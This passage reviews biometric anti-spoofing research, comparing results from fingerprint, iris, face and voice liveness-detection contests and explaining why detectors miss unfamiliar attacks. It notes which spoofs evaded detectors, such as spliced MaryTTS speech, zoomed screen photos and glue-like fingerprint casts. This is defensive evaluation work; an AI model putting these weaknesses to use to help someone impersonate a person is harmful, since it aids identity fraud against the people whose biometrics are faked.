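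The table suggests another cause. All four entries did much worse on cooperative casts with the Green Bit scanner than with the Dermalog one. The Green Bit test casts included a glue and a mixture called Mix 1, while the Dermalog ones were both silicone rubbers, like one of the training materials. The scanners also differed, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the materials were the cause. But detectors handled Mix 1 far better in the 2019 test, when the training data included wood glue. Micheletto and colleagues conclude that detectors trained without any glue could not tell glue-like fakes from live fingers. The test materials were formally "unseen" in both years, but the 2021 ones were less like anything in the training data.

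### Fingerprints in 2023: unidentified scanners

The 2023 round included two unfamiliar scanners. Entrants received 1,250 genuine prints from each of four devices, but they got fakes only for the Green Bit and Dermalog models used in 2021. For the other two, a Jenetric and an Integrated Biometrics scanner, the organisers supplied no fakes and withheld the names and technical details. A company that buys a new scanner is in a similar position, because it can collect genuine prints from its staff in an afternoon but needs skilled people to make good casts.

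Micheletto, Casula and colleagues (2023), in *LivDet2023*, report that the 17 entries accepted on average 14.91% of spoofs on the identified scanners and 39.58% on the unidentified ones. The test on the unidentified scanners used only phone-screen fakes, so part of the gap could in principle come from the kind of fake. Averaging the published results for each scanner and kind of fake separates the two:

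| Scanner | Fakes in training | Cooperative casts accepted | Phone-screen fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Bit | Yes | 25.7% | 21.3% |
| Dermalog | Yes | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Jenetric | No | Not tested | 25.4% |
| Integrated Biometrics | No | Not tested | 53.7% |

On phone-screen fakes alone, the average is about 15% for the identified scanners and 40% for the others, so the kind of fake explains almost none of the gap. Most of the gap came from the Integrated Biometrics scanner, the only one of the four that the organisers list as a hybrid rather than an optical device. Three entries from the University of Naples accepted at least 99.96% of its fakes while rejecting almost no genuine prints. The Jenetric scanner, which is optical like the Green Bit one, was only a little harder. An unfamiliar way of capturing the print may therefore matter more than an unfamiliar brand, though two scanners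 are too few to be sure.

The winner, Peking University's best entry, caught most fakes even on the unidentified scanners, accepting 1.56% of them on the Jenetric scanner and 4.38% on the Integrated Biometrics scanner. Its designers trained it only on the two identified scanners and tried to make it ignore features specific to a scanner. The tradeoff was that it rejected 11.13% of genuine prints on the Integrated Biometrics scanner, against 0.2% or less on the identified scanners.

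More training data didn't reliably help either. The company JIIOV entered the same method twice, once with additional data. On the Green Bit scanner, the version with more data accepted 38.39% of phone-screen fakes, compared with 4.81% for the other. Dermalog's extra data had seemed an advantage two years earlier, so the kind of data probably matters more than the amount.

### Irises

The iris contests are smaller, with three or four competitors in each round from 2013 to 2020. Das, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)*, list the best result of each:

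| Round | Competitors | Attacks in the test data | Genuine eyes rejected | Spoofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3 | Printed irises, patterned contact lenses | 28.6% | 5.7% |
| 2015 | 4 | Same two types | 1.68% | 5.48% |
| 2017 | 3 | Same two types | 3.36% | 14.71% |
| 2020 | 3 | Five types | 0.46% | 59.10% |

A separate 2014 contest, MobILive, used only paper printouts, and its winner's two error rates averaged 0.25%. Contact lenses, which cover a living eye, therefore account for much of the worse results in the table. Accuracy on spoofs had already worsened in 2017, before the organisers added any new type of attack.

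In 2020 the organisers added cadaver eyes, eyes shown on an e-reader screen, and a group of artificial eyes that included dolls' eyes and printouts with a lens or plastic dome on top. They also supplied no official training set. Entrants could use any data they had, including all the earlier contest data, and received five examples of each attack to show the format. The winner came from the University of Santiago, Chile, and the company TOC Biometrics, and the runner-up from the Fraunhofer Institute for Computer Graphics Research in Germany. The organisers also ran detectors from research groups outside the ranking, including two from Michigan State University, the better of which is in the last column:

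| Share of spoofs accepted | Images | Winner | Runner-up | Michigan State detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned contact lenses | 4,336 | 66.01% | 72.80% | 3.85% |
| Cadaver eyes | 1,094 | 86.10% | 0% | 0.18% |
| Printed eyes | 1,049 | 23.64% | 14.87% | 2.38% |
| Artificial eyes and add-ons | 541 | 25.69% | 19.04% | 0.18% |
| Eyes on an e-reader screen | 81 | 9.87% | 53.08% | 1.23% |
| All spoofs | 7,101 | 59.10% | 48.68% | 2.76% |
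| *Genuine eyes rejected* | 5,331 | 0.46% | 11.59% | 1.61% |

The winner accepted 59.10% of the spoofs, but that figure depends on the mix of attacks, since contact lenses made up 61% of them. If each type counted equally, the winner would have accepted 42%, which is still far too many for any use. The winning team had designed its detector for printed eyes and patterned lenses, yet it accepted two-thirds of the lenses. The runner-up caught every cadaver eye, while the winner missed most of them. Which attacks got through depended heavily on the detector, even though these two entries scored less than half a point apart.

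The Michigan State detector's results show that all five types of attack could be detected. Its developers had trained it on a large private collection and two public ones, which together covered all five types and included 1,200 images of cadaver eyes. Michigan State was helping the organisers, so the developers could have looked at the test data, but they declared that they had not trained on it. Notre Dame's detector was trained only on genuine eyes and contact lenses, yet it accepted 50.74% of the contact lenses. Overall, it did about as badly as the winner. Das and colleagues suspect that it failed to recognise new brands and patterns of lens. If they are right, sorting attacks into "seen" and "unseen" is a poor way to separate the easy cases from the hard ones.

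The organisers still run the 2020 test on an online platform, where researchers can submit new detectors to be tested on images they cannot see.

The 2023 round added images of irises that do not belong to anyone. The organisers generated them with NVIDIA networks trained on near-infrared scans, according to *Generating a Biometrically Unique and Realistic Iris Database* (2025). The two error rates for the best of the eight entries averaged 37.31%, and the organisers again concluded that the problem was unsolved.

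### Faces: the academic contests

The first face contests were easy. In 2011 six teams tried to detect printed photographs held up to a camera, and most separated them cleanly from real people. The 2013 contest added photos and videos shown on screens, and two of the eight teams made no errors. Both contests drew the training and test data from the same collection, so the perfect scores are weak evidence that the methods would work on photographs from another printer or camera.

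Later organisers made generalisation the main difficulty. A 2017 contest on phone cameras, with 13 teams, tested systems on lighting conditions, printers and screens, and phone models that were absent from the training data, first separately and then together. The series that the Chinese Academy of Sciences runs with the organisation ChaLearn began in 2019 with footage from ordinary, depth and infrared cameras. In 2020 entrants trained their systems on faces from one ethnic group and had to detect attacks involving faces from other groups. The 2021 round used realistic three-dimensional masks, and a 2023 round used low-quality surveillance footage.

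Deepfake videos need a different kind of detector, because the attacker manipulates the picture itself instead of holding something up to the camera. The largest contest for these was the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC), which Facebook and its partners ran in 2019 and 2020, with more than 2,000 participants. Entrants could submit repeatedly against a public test set, where the best entry scored 82.56%. Facebook then ran the entries on a private set of 10,000 videos, which included ordinary internet clips and footage of paid actors. The best entry there scored 65.18%, where guessing would score about 50%, and the order of the leading entries changed considerably. The drop probably reflects both tuning to the public set and the unfamiliar footage in the private one. The voice contest of 2021 had a similar drop in its deepfake task.

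The 2024 round of the ChaLearn series combined physical and digital attacks in a single contest. A bank checking a customer's selfie would prefer one detector that catches both a photo of a photo and a manipulated video. The data came from *Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2024), which also tested specialised detectors on both kinds of attack. In one experiment, the researchers merged a collection of photo and video replays with a collection of deepfakes. A detector designed for replays averaged 17.42% across the two error rates, and one designed for manipulated faces averaged 19.13%. The paper's own method averaged 1.63%, but developers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

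In one condition, the contest tested detectors only on attacks of a kind missing from their training data, physical in one half and digital in the other. *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2024) reports that 133 teams registered and 13 reached the final stage, where they submitted their code for the organisers to run. *Joint Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection Via Simulating Spoofing Clues* (2024) describes the winning team's method. The team altered its training images to imitate the traces that attacks leave, such as the colour shifts and ripple patterns of a re-photographed screen or the distorted edges of a swapped face. The detector could then learn these traces without examples of the missing attacks. This works as long as the designers can guess what traces a new attack will leave, which they probably could here because the contest's categories were public.

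### Faces: NIST's test of commercial software

Academic contests attract mostly university teams, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited companies to submit detectors, and in 2023 it tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers. The test covered about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine samples, mostly still photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) distinguishes impersonation, in which the attacker wants to pass as someone else, from evasion, in which the attacker wants to avoid being recognised, for example at a casino.

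NIST used nine types of attack, all documented publicly, but named only the three that several developers detected well. It left the others undisclosed so that developers could not tune their software to them. The table shows the share of attacks that the best algorithm accepted, at a threshold that rejects 1% of genuine photographs:

| Attack | Impersonation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or tablet held to the camera | 0% | 0.9% |
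| The same, zoomed in so that frame and hands are out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | – | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | – | 12% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | – | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | – | 5.2% |

These are best-case results, because each cell gives the leading algorithm's result for that attack, and no developer led on every attack. NIST also chose each threshold to fit the results, which a customer could not do in advance. The silicone mask result rests on 207 photographs, so an algorithm that missed none of them could still have a true error rate above 1%.

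The zoomed photographs show the same attack, but with the edge of the tablet and the attacker's fingers out of view. Every algorithm made more errors on them, in some cases far more. Many detectors had evidently learned to spot a handheld tablet, and an attacker can remove that clue by standing closer to the camera.

Ngan and colleagues also found that adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms beat the best single one on every type of impersonation attack. This suggests that different developers' detectors miss different spoofs. Many algorithms did better with video than with a still photograph. NIST did not test detectors that use special hardware or ask the user to move, or digital injection attacks, in which the attacker feeds a fake picture to the software in place of the camera's.

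### Faces: the Department of Homeland Security's tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests complete products for checking identity remotely, with real volunteers and phones. Active products either ask the user to do something, such as turn their head, or record a short video, while passive ones judge an ordinary selfie. The first test was the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. Its spoof detection part, described in Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, covered six active and 15 passive products and involved 661 volunteers. DHS wanted products to reject fewer than 3% of genuine users and accept fewer than 3% of attacks.

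No active product met the target for genuine users. The best rejected 3.5% of them and the worst 58.6%. The active products did better on security. Ten of the 12 combinations of product and phone type (iPhone or Android) met the security target against the simplest class of attacks, and six of 12 met it against the two more sophisticated classes. Nine of the 15 passive products met the target for genuine users, but fewer than half of the 45 combinations of passive product and attack class met the security target.

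Two active and two passive products stopped every attack, but Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that another product failed on 88% of attacks that used a screen or a printout. The median was 2%, so the typical product's performance was a poor guide to that of any particular product. The active products failed for 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those over 45.

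DHS repeated the exercise in 2025 as the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Some active products again had higher error rates among older users, according to the vendor Paravision. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports results for six active and 12 passive products. Eight passive products rejected acceptably few genuine users, but only one, Paravision's, also met the security threshold. It accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three active products met the security threshold. One of them stopped every attack but rejected 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% that DHS allowed.

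Idemia led the active group in both tests, stopping every attack in the earlier one and accepting 3.3% of attacks in 2025. The product, the phones or the attacks may have changed in between, so this doesn't prove that the product got worse, but it does show that a perfect score in one test is weak evidence of how a product will do in the next. Another vendor, Aware, entered both an active and a passive product. The active one blocked all attacks in the two simpler classes, and the passive one blocked all attacks in the most sophisticated class, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. Companies choose which of their results to publicise, and DHS had replaced the vendors' names with codes, so buyers could see the full range of results but not which vendors did worst.

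That may change. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, October 2026) describes plans for the second rally, which include harder data, repeated tests and a new part on deepfake detection. DHS intends to publish named results in the third rally. Harder data would be welcome, since Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), from DHS and its test laboratory, found that commercial spoof detectors performed significantly worse in dim light and when the software took the picture automatically.

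### Patterns across the three body parts

When organisers kept to one familiar kind of attack, the best detectors nearly solved it. This happened with printed irises in 2014, with photographs and screens in the early face contests, and with the same attacks in NIST's test ten years later. Errors jumped when the kind of attack changed, and earlier results were a poor guide to this. Spoof errors were about 5% to 7% in three fingerprint rounds with withheld materials, then reached 27% in 2021. The earlier rounds had tested detectors on new materials of roughly familiar types.

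The extra errors were mostly accepted spoofs. In the 2021 fingerprint round and the 2020 iris round, the best entries accepted far more spoofs than before but rejected fewer genuine samples than in any earlier round. This is likely because entrants had plenty of genuine samples that resembled those in the test. Even in 2023, they had genuine prints from the unidentified scanners. In the 2021 voice contest, by contrast, the genuine speech came from unfamiliar sources, and detectors tended to reject it. Accepted spoofs are harder to notice in use than rejected genuine samples, because rejected customers complain.

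The DHS tests are the main exception. In those tests, the active products had more trouble with genuine users, especially older people, than with attackers. A contest that scores stored images cannot measure this, since nobody in it has to hold a phone steady or follow instructions. So a bank can't use a low rate of rejected genuine samples in LivDet or NIST's test to predict how many customers will fail to get through.

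The differences between detectors were often as large as the differences between attacks. On one unidentified scanner in 2023, entries accepted between 0.85% and 100% of the same fakes. The contests therefore indicate that good detection of unfamiliar spoofs is possible, but that a buyer cannot assume a given detector provides it.

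## Why detectors miss attacks they were not trained on

Detectors miss unfamiliar spoofs largely because training rewards them for using any difference that separates the genuine recordings in the training data from the fakes. The easiest differences to find are often side effects of the tools that made those fakes, and a fake made with another tool may lack them.

### Traces of particular tools

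Many older speech synthesisers and voice converters produce sound with a vocoder, a simplified model of the human voice. Vocoders handle phase, meaning how the component waves of a sound line up in time, crudely because human hearing is fairly insensitive to it. Sahidullah and colleagues describe detectors that look for this unnatural phase. They note that some voice converters reuse the phase of the real person whose speech they convert, so these detectors are unlikely to catch them. Splicing, which joins snippets of recorded speech, can instead make the pitch jump at the joins. Training a detector only on vocoder output does not expose it to such jumps.

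Lavrentyeva, Novoselov and Simonchik (2017), in *Anti-spoofing Methods for Automatic Speaker Verification System*, describe their entry in the 2015 voice contest. After experiments on the training data, they added a first check that rejected any recording containing a stretch of exact digital silence. The rule was sensible for that data because real microphones always pick up a little noise, but the team acknowledged that it would be useless once a recording had passed through a noisy channel.

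The second-placed entry had an EER of 0.008% on the known attacks and 3.92% on the withheld ones, nearly 500 times as high. The entries in third to fifth place had EERs below 0.06% on known attacks and about 5% on withheld ones. The winner had the worst result of the five on known attacks and the best on withheld ones, so choosing among these detectors by their results on known attacks would have meant rejecting the best one.

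More varied training data would help, but a dataset can include many attacks that are much alike. Wang and colleagues list eight attacks in the ASVspoof 5 training data, all of them neural speech synthesisers. Three were versions of GlowTTS and three were versions of GradTTS. None was a voice converter or used splicing.

### Known, varied and unknown attacks in 2019

The 2019 voice contest could test whether errors rise steadily as attacks share less with the training data. Its organisers had sorted the attacks into known ones, varied ones that shared one of two main components with a training attack, and unknown ones that shared neither. Nautsch and colleagues compared the five best entries on synthetic and converted speech and found that they did about as well on unknown attacks as on known ones, and sometimes better. On varied attacks, the results ranged from good to very bad. A single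 varied attack, called A17, accounted for most of the difference.

A17 is a voice converter that changes the voice with the same kind of neural network as A05, an attack in the training data. A05 rebuilds the speech from scratch with a vocoder, but A17 filters the source speaker's real recording until it resembles the target, so much of the human recording survives. Wang and colleagues note in their 2019 description of the data that this method had already shown the strongest spoofing ability in a 2018 voice conversion contest.

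The entries differed widely in their detection cost on A17. This cost runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the detector adds nothing. Even a perfect detector would have scored 0.42 on A17, because the cost also counts the verification system's own mistakes. The winner came close to that minimum with 0.44, while the other four scored between 0.78 and 0.88. Among entries that used a single detector instead of a combination, the one with the best overall result scored 0.99 on A17.

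The scoring formula probably makes A17 look worse than it would be for a bank. A17 barely fooled the verification software, whose equal error rate rose only from 2.48% to 3.92%, so the formula treated rejecting a genuine speaker as about 26 times as bad as accepting an A17 spoof. A detector that could catch A17 only by rejecting many real people therefore scored very poorly. But Todisco and colleagues describe A17 as the hardest of the 13 attacks to detect, and a detector used without verification software, for example to screen recordings posted online, would have to catch it alone.

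The organisers offered two explanations for the odd pattern. The unknown attacks may have left traces much like those of the known ones, which would make the good results on them less impressive. Or the varied attacks may have been peculiar in some way. That would be worse, because it would mean that knowing part of an attack helps little and that a forger might beat a detector by slightly adjusting an attack.

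Both explanations are probably partly right. Attack A09 used a neural network and a vocoder that no training attack had used. But two of the training attacks also combined neural synthesis with conventional vocoders, so A09 was less new than a list of its components suggests. A17 replaced the component that produces the sound, where detectors find many of their clues. Counting shared components treats the two main parts of an attack as equally important, but one may matter more to a detector than the other.

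A fake's resemblance to the real voice did not reliably predict how hard it was to detect. The organisers mapped all the recordings using features from speaker recognition, and the fakes from three neural synthesisers and a splicing system overlapped with genuine speech. The splicing system appeared in both the training data, as A04, and the evaluation data, as A16. A16 raised the verification software's EER to almost 65%, yet its typical detection cost was among the lowest. A17 hardly fooled the verification software, but it was the attack that detectors missed.

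### The return of an old synthesiser

A16 used the splicing system MaryTTS, which the 2015 contest had withheld from training and labelled S10. MaryTTS joins snippets from recordings of the victim and smooths only the joins, so the sound within each snippet is close to a real recording. It has appeared in three contests under different training conditions, which gives a rare chance to see how well the same method works as detectors and their training data change.

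S10 was the hardest attack to detect in the 2015 contest. *Spoofing Detection Goes Noisy* (2016) reports that it was harder to detect than the other withheld attacks with every classifier and set of acoustic features tried. It raised the average error rate for withheld attacks so much that the researchers left it out of their average. *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) reports that attacks made with vocoders posed less of a threat to the 2015 detectors. Eight of that year's ten attacks used the same vocoder, so a detector that relied on its traces would have done well on nearly everything except S10.

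By 2019 MaryTTS was one of the easier attacks to detect. Wang and colleagues suggested that this showed how rapidly detectors had advanced, though they warned that results from the 2015 and 2019 contests are not directly comparable. A simpler explanation is that the 2019 training data included MaryTTS, unlike the 2015 training data.

ASVspoof 5 suggests that detectors had not got better at catching spliced speech in general. MaryTTS, an old splicing system, returned there as A19. Wang and colleagues found that, for the better half of the closed-condition entries, A19 was again the hardest attack to detect, nine years later. The easiest were A21 and A29, two recent synthesisers that clone a voice from a short sample. Entrants had some warning because the development data contained another splicing system, A12, but the rules allowed them to use that data only to check their detectors, not to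 train them.

| Contest | Spliced speech in the training data | How detectors did on MaryTTS |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | No | Hardest attack |
| 2019 | Yes, MaryTTS itself | Among the lowest detection costs |
| 2024, closed condition | No | Hardest attack |
| 2024, open condition | Depended on the team | Among the easiest attacks |

It is hard to tell whether outside data or pre-trained speech models made A19 easy to detect in the open condition. Some teams may have trained on older contest data, which contain MaryTTS speech.

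In the open condition, the hardest attack to detect was A28, with a detection cost of 0.33. A detector that accepted every recording would score 1, and one that wrongly rejected 11% of genuine speech and accepted 11% of A28's fakes would score about 0.33. A28 was a ready-made copy of a voice cloner called YourTTS, which anyone could download. The development data also contained a YourTTS system, A14, so entrants had already seen the design of the attack on which the best detectors did worst.

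The ranking of the three leading closed-condition entries also changed from attack to attack, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting to particular attacks. Which acoustic features work best depends on the attack too. In *Spoofing Detection Goes Noisy*, one set of features generally had lower errors than a standard alternative, but not on attack S10.

MaryTTS is still a problem for some newer systems. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes a single network that both verifies the speaker and rejects fakes. On ASVspoof 5, the network's scores for A19, the MaryTTS attack, and for several attacks designed to mislead detectors overlapped with its scores for real speech.

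### Leaving one kind of attack out

Everything else about the contests had also changed by the time MaryTTS came back, so its return was not a controlled comparison. Paul, Sahidullah and Saha (2019) ran a controlled comparison in *Generalization of Spoofing Countermeasures*. They trained the same simple detector, of the older two-model type, several times, leaving out one broad kind of fake each time, and tested each version on all kinds.

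On the 2015 data, they left out either the speech synthesis attacks or the voice conversion attacks. They also tried two kinds of acoustic features. Static features describe the sound at each moment, and dynamic features describe how it changes from one moment to the next. The table shows EERs on the ten evaluation attacks, using the constant-Q features that later became a standard baseline:

| Fakes in the training data | Static: average | Static: S10 only | Dynamic: average | Dynamic: S10 only |
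|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis and conversion | 2.25% | 19.11% | 0.44% | 0.94% |
| Conversion only | 2.68% | 21.77% | 1.52% | 0.72% |
| Synthesis only | 9.56% | 6.05% | 9.24% | 35.20% |

Leaving voice conversion out of the training data hurt detection far more on average than leaving out speech synthesis. Paul and colleagues conclude that converted speech better represents the range of attacks. The makeup of the training data also matters, because its two synthesis attacks were versions of the same synthesiser, so without conversion the detector was trained on attacks from only that one system.

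S10 is a speech synthesiser that splices recordings. Leaving synthesis out of the training data made little difference to how well the detector caught it, evidently because the synthesiser in that data used a vocoder and had little in common with S10. Leaving out conversion made S10 far harder to catch with dynamic features but much easier with static ones, where including the three conversion attacks tripled the error. So a team can't assume that training on more known attacks will improve its detector on a particular new one.

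Paul and colleagues repeated the experiment with data from another contest, BTAS 2016, in which all the fakes, including the synthetic and converted speech, had been played through a loudspeaker. The average EER on replays of genuine speech was 1.27% when the training data included every kind of fake and 23.86% when it left out those replays. Leaving out synthetic or converted speech instead had little effect, and the error on the missing kind was only 0.10% or 0.13%.

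The researchers concluded that a detector learns more from replays of genuine speech than from synthetic or converted speech. Their results for individual devices suggest why. The synthetic and converted speech was all played from a laptop, sometimes with a better loudspeaker attached. A detector trained only on that speech did quite well on genuine speech replayed from a laptop, with EERs of 7.20% and 0.43%. On replays from two phones into the same laptop, its EERs were 48.79% and 43.96%, almost the same as guessing. It had apparently learned what laptop loudspeakers sound like. The device can't be the whole explanation, because the EER was only 10.02% for a replay from one of those phones into a different phone. But the equipment explains the errors better than the intuitive division into replay, synthesis and conversion does.

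### Harder, or merely different

An attack can defeat a detector because it leaves so few traces that any detector would struggle with it, or because it leaves clear traces that the detector was not trained on. The difference matters to defenders, and *Harder or Different?* (Müller, Evans and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure it.

Suppose a team trains a detector on a data set D and tests it on a new data set D′, and the error goes up. Müller and colleagues train a second detector of the same design on part of D′ itself, to see how well it can do after learning from the new data. Writing E(A→B) for the EER of a detector trained on A and tested on B, the increase splits into two parts:

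E(D→D′) − E(D→D) = [E(D′→D′) − E(D→D)] + [E(D→D′) − E(D′→D′)]

The first bracket measures "hardness" and is large if even a detector trained on the new data does worse on that data than the old detector did on its own. The second measures "difference" and is large if training on the new data would have removed the errors. In an invented example, a detector has an EER of 2% on its own data and 20% on new data, an increase of 18 points. If a detector trained on the new data gets 3% there, hardness accounts for 1 point and difference for 17.

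The researchers used the synthetic and converted speech of the 2019 contest as D, and tried four detector designs, two of them built on pre-trained speech models. They mixed the 2019 data and split them at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so that D→D meant testing on familiar attacks. They also trimmed the silence at the start and end of every recording, because earlier detectors had learned to use its length as a clue. The table gives the average of the four designs, calculated from the published figures, in percentage points of EER:

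| New data | Increase in error | Due to hardness | Due to difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 speech cut to a quarter of a second | 24.8 | 16.0 | 8.8 |
| 2021 telephone speech (same attacks) | 14.6 | 2.0 | 12.6 |
| 2021 deepfakes | 18.5 | −0.1 | 18.6 |
| In-the-Wild (clips of politicians and celebrities) | 45.1 | −2.1 | 47.2 |

The quarter-second test is a useful check on the method because cutting a recording that short removes information, which should make detection harder. The method attributed about two-thirds of the damage in that test to hardness. For the deepfakes and the clips of public figures, it attributed essentially all of the damage to difference. The small negative numbers mean that those collections were slightly easier than the 2019 data for a detector trained on them.

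The EER of one of the four designs, a small neural network, rose by 78 points on the clips of public figures. An EER above 50% is worse than guessing. The detector tended to give the fakes higher scores than the genuine recordings, so what it had learned from the 2019 data misled it on these clips.

For comparison, Müller and colleagues cite an experiment on image recognition in which accuracy fell by about 15 points on new pictures, 10 because the pictures were harder and 5 because they differed from the training pictures. Speech detectors seem to depend more on the details of their training data than image classifiers do.

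If new attacks were harder to detect, examples of them would not be enough, and a defender would need a better detector or a separate safeguard, such as a call back to the customer. If new attacks are mostly different, existing designs can catch them once somebody has collected examples and retrained the detector. Müller and colleagues therefore doubt that building larger detectors, then the main trend in research, will solve the problem. A bank would probably benefit more from obtaining new fakes quickly. It would still be exposed from the first use of a new attack until it retrained its detector on examples from the first victims.

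The increases were smaller for the two designs that used pre-trained speech models. They were 14 and 15 points on the 2021 deepfakes, compared with 18 and 27 for the other two designs, and 30 and 31 points on the clips of public figures, compared with 41 and 78. Müller and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models may extract less specific features. Making a detector bigger may not help, but pre-training on more ordinary speech apparently does.

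There are two reasons to be careful with the "difference" result. First, the random split put fakes from the same tools on both sides, so a detector trained on the new data could also learn accidental quirks of that collection. For instance, if a politician's genuine and fake clips came from different kinds of video, a detector could score well just by telling the kinds of video apart. This would make the new data look easier than they are, and some of the hardness would be counted as difference. Second, the new collections differed from the 2019 data in their recordings as well as their attacks. The telephone test used the same attacks as the 2019 data, so its 12.6 points of difference came from the transmission. The study shows convincingly that unfamiliarity is the main problem, but not how much of it comes from unfamiliar attacks.

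### What a test on unseen attacks measures

In the contests, an attack is "unseen" if the organisers kept recordings of it out of the training data. Because the label depends on the training data, MaryTTS could go from hardest to easy and back without changing much. The label also doesn't indicate how much the attack's traces differ from familiar ones. A09 used an ordinary method with new components, while the fingerprint detectors that handled several new materials failed in 2021 on glue-like ones.

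The size of the test sets can also be misleading. The 63,882 spoofed recordings in the 2019 evaluation data for synthetic and converted speech came from only 13 attacks, of which 11 were new. Having thousands of recordings per attack makes the error rate for each attack precise, but it doesn't add new attacks. If the 11 had been a random sample of the methods that real forgers will use, and a detector had caught every one, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with the detector missing up to 24% of forgers' methods. With the 16 attacks of ASVspoof 5, the figure would be 17%. The true uncertainty is larger because organisers don't sample at random, but use what volunteers can build and what is available at the time.

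A bad result on an unseen attack is therefore much more informative than a good one. When a detector fails on A17 or A19, its owner learns of a specific attack that works, however the organisers chose it. A detector that catches ten new attacks has been shown to catch only those ten, and a forger can keep trying other tools, including free ones such as MaryTTS.

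## Failures caused by changes in recordings rather than attacks

A detector can also fail because the genuine samples in a test differ from those in its training data. The organisers of the voice contests focused mostly on new attacks, and until 2021 they took each round's genuine speech for training and testing from a single collection. When they changed the genuine speech as well, that change hurt the detectors' performance far more than the new attacks did.

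### New speakers in the 2021 deepfake task

In the 2021 deepfake task, 23 of 33 detectors had an equal error rate below 10% on the progress set, and the best was below 1%. Every detector had an equal error rate above 15% on the evaluation set.

The evaluation set added compression settings, attacks and speakers to those in the progress set. All the genuine speech in the progress set came from the 2019 contest's studio recordings. The evaluation set added 26 speakers from the 2018 and 2020 voice conversion contests.

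To find out which change mattered, Liu and colleagues recalculated the EER using genuine and spoofed recordings from different sources:

| Genuine speech from | Spoofs from | Winner | Runner-up | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | All sources | 15.63% | 16.04% | 22.38% |
| 2018 contest only | All sources | 23.39% | 27.64% | 34.44% |
| 2020 contest only | All sources | 16.98% | 19.77% | 31.48% |
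| 2019 collection only | All sources | 0.55% | 2.05% | 3.56% |
| 2019 collection only | 2019 collection only | 0.33% | 2.41% | 6.21% |
| 2019 collection only | 2018 and 2020 contests | 0.60% | 1.98% | 3.09% |

With the same spoofs, the winner's EER was 15.63% when the test included all the genuine speech and 0.55% when it included only the familiar genuine speech. The new attacks therefore caused almost none of the error. The runner-up and the baseline had lower error rates on the new spoofs than on the old ones.

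The five best entries and the baseline scored spoofs about the same whatever their source, but they consistently gave lower scores to genuine speech from the two new sources. As a result, many real people scored no higher than the spoofs. The EER of 15.63% doesn't reveal this imbalance because it is measured at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. A company that had set its threshold on familiar speech would still have caught nearly all the spoofs but rejected many genuine speakers from the new sources.

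The 0.60% on the new fakes is probably due in part to detectors giving low scores to everything from an unfamiliar source, fakes and real people alike. But the winner could still tell the new speakers from fakes to some extent. Its EER was 17% on one source and 23% on the other, while a detector that could not tell them apart at all would have had an EER near 50%.

The teams could not have discovered the problem on the leaderboard, because the progress set contained none of the new speakers. In that year's replay task, the progress set already contained recordings from real rooms, and the entries performed about as poorly in the evaluation phase as in the progress phase.

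Researchers can check how a detector handles unfamiliar speakers by testing each set of fakes against several kinds of genuine speech. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) pairs more than 160 speech generators with nine collections of genuine recordings and calculates an equal error rate (EER) for each pair. A single pooled EER would not show which kind of genuine speech a detector handles badly.

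Detectors trained on more varied speech can still do poorly on clean studio recordings. The four ASVspoof 5 entries that were also tested on older contest data had EERs of 3% to 4% on their own contest's speech, but 16% to 27% on the synthetic and converted speech from the 2019 contest. On the In-the-Wild clips of public figures, their EERs were 7% to 15%. The entry that did best on In-the-Wild did worst on the 2019 speech, according to Wang and colleagues. These collections differ in their attacks as well as their recordings, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

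### Silence as a clue

In the 2019 data, pauses were an accidental clue to which recordings were fake. Recordings of real people usually began and ended with a pause, but many of the fakes did not. Developers often trim silence from the recordings they use to train speech synthesisers, so the synthesisers produce little or none.

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, trained a small neural network on one number per recording, the length of the silence at the start. The network had an equal error rate of 15.1% on the 2019 evaluation data, without any information about the voice.

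They then tested whether ordinary detectors relied on silence too. RawNet2's EER rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when they trimmed the silence from its training data. When they trained another detector on untrimmed recordings and trimmed only the test recordings, its EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32%.

In a further experiment, they trained three detector designs with and without the silence and tested each on familiar attacks (the development data) and mostly new ones (the evaluation data):

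| Design | Familiar attacks, with silence | Familiar attacks, trimmed | Mostly new attacks, with silence | Mostly new attacks, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 7.08% | 8.83% | 5.87% | 27.23% |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 0.15% | 0.68% | 7.48% | 26.27% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.84% | 6.21% | 8.33% | 27.28% |

Without silence in the recordings, the detectors still caught most fakes from the systems in their training data, but they missed many more of the new ones. Much of their apparent ability to generalise had come from a clue that the new attacks happened to share with the old. This may also help explain why the best 2019 entries did about as well on unknown attacks as on known ones. But those entries were much more accurate than the three designs in the table, so they may have depended less on silence.

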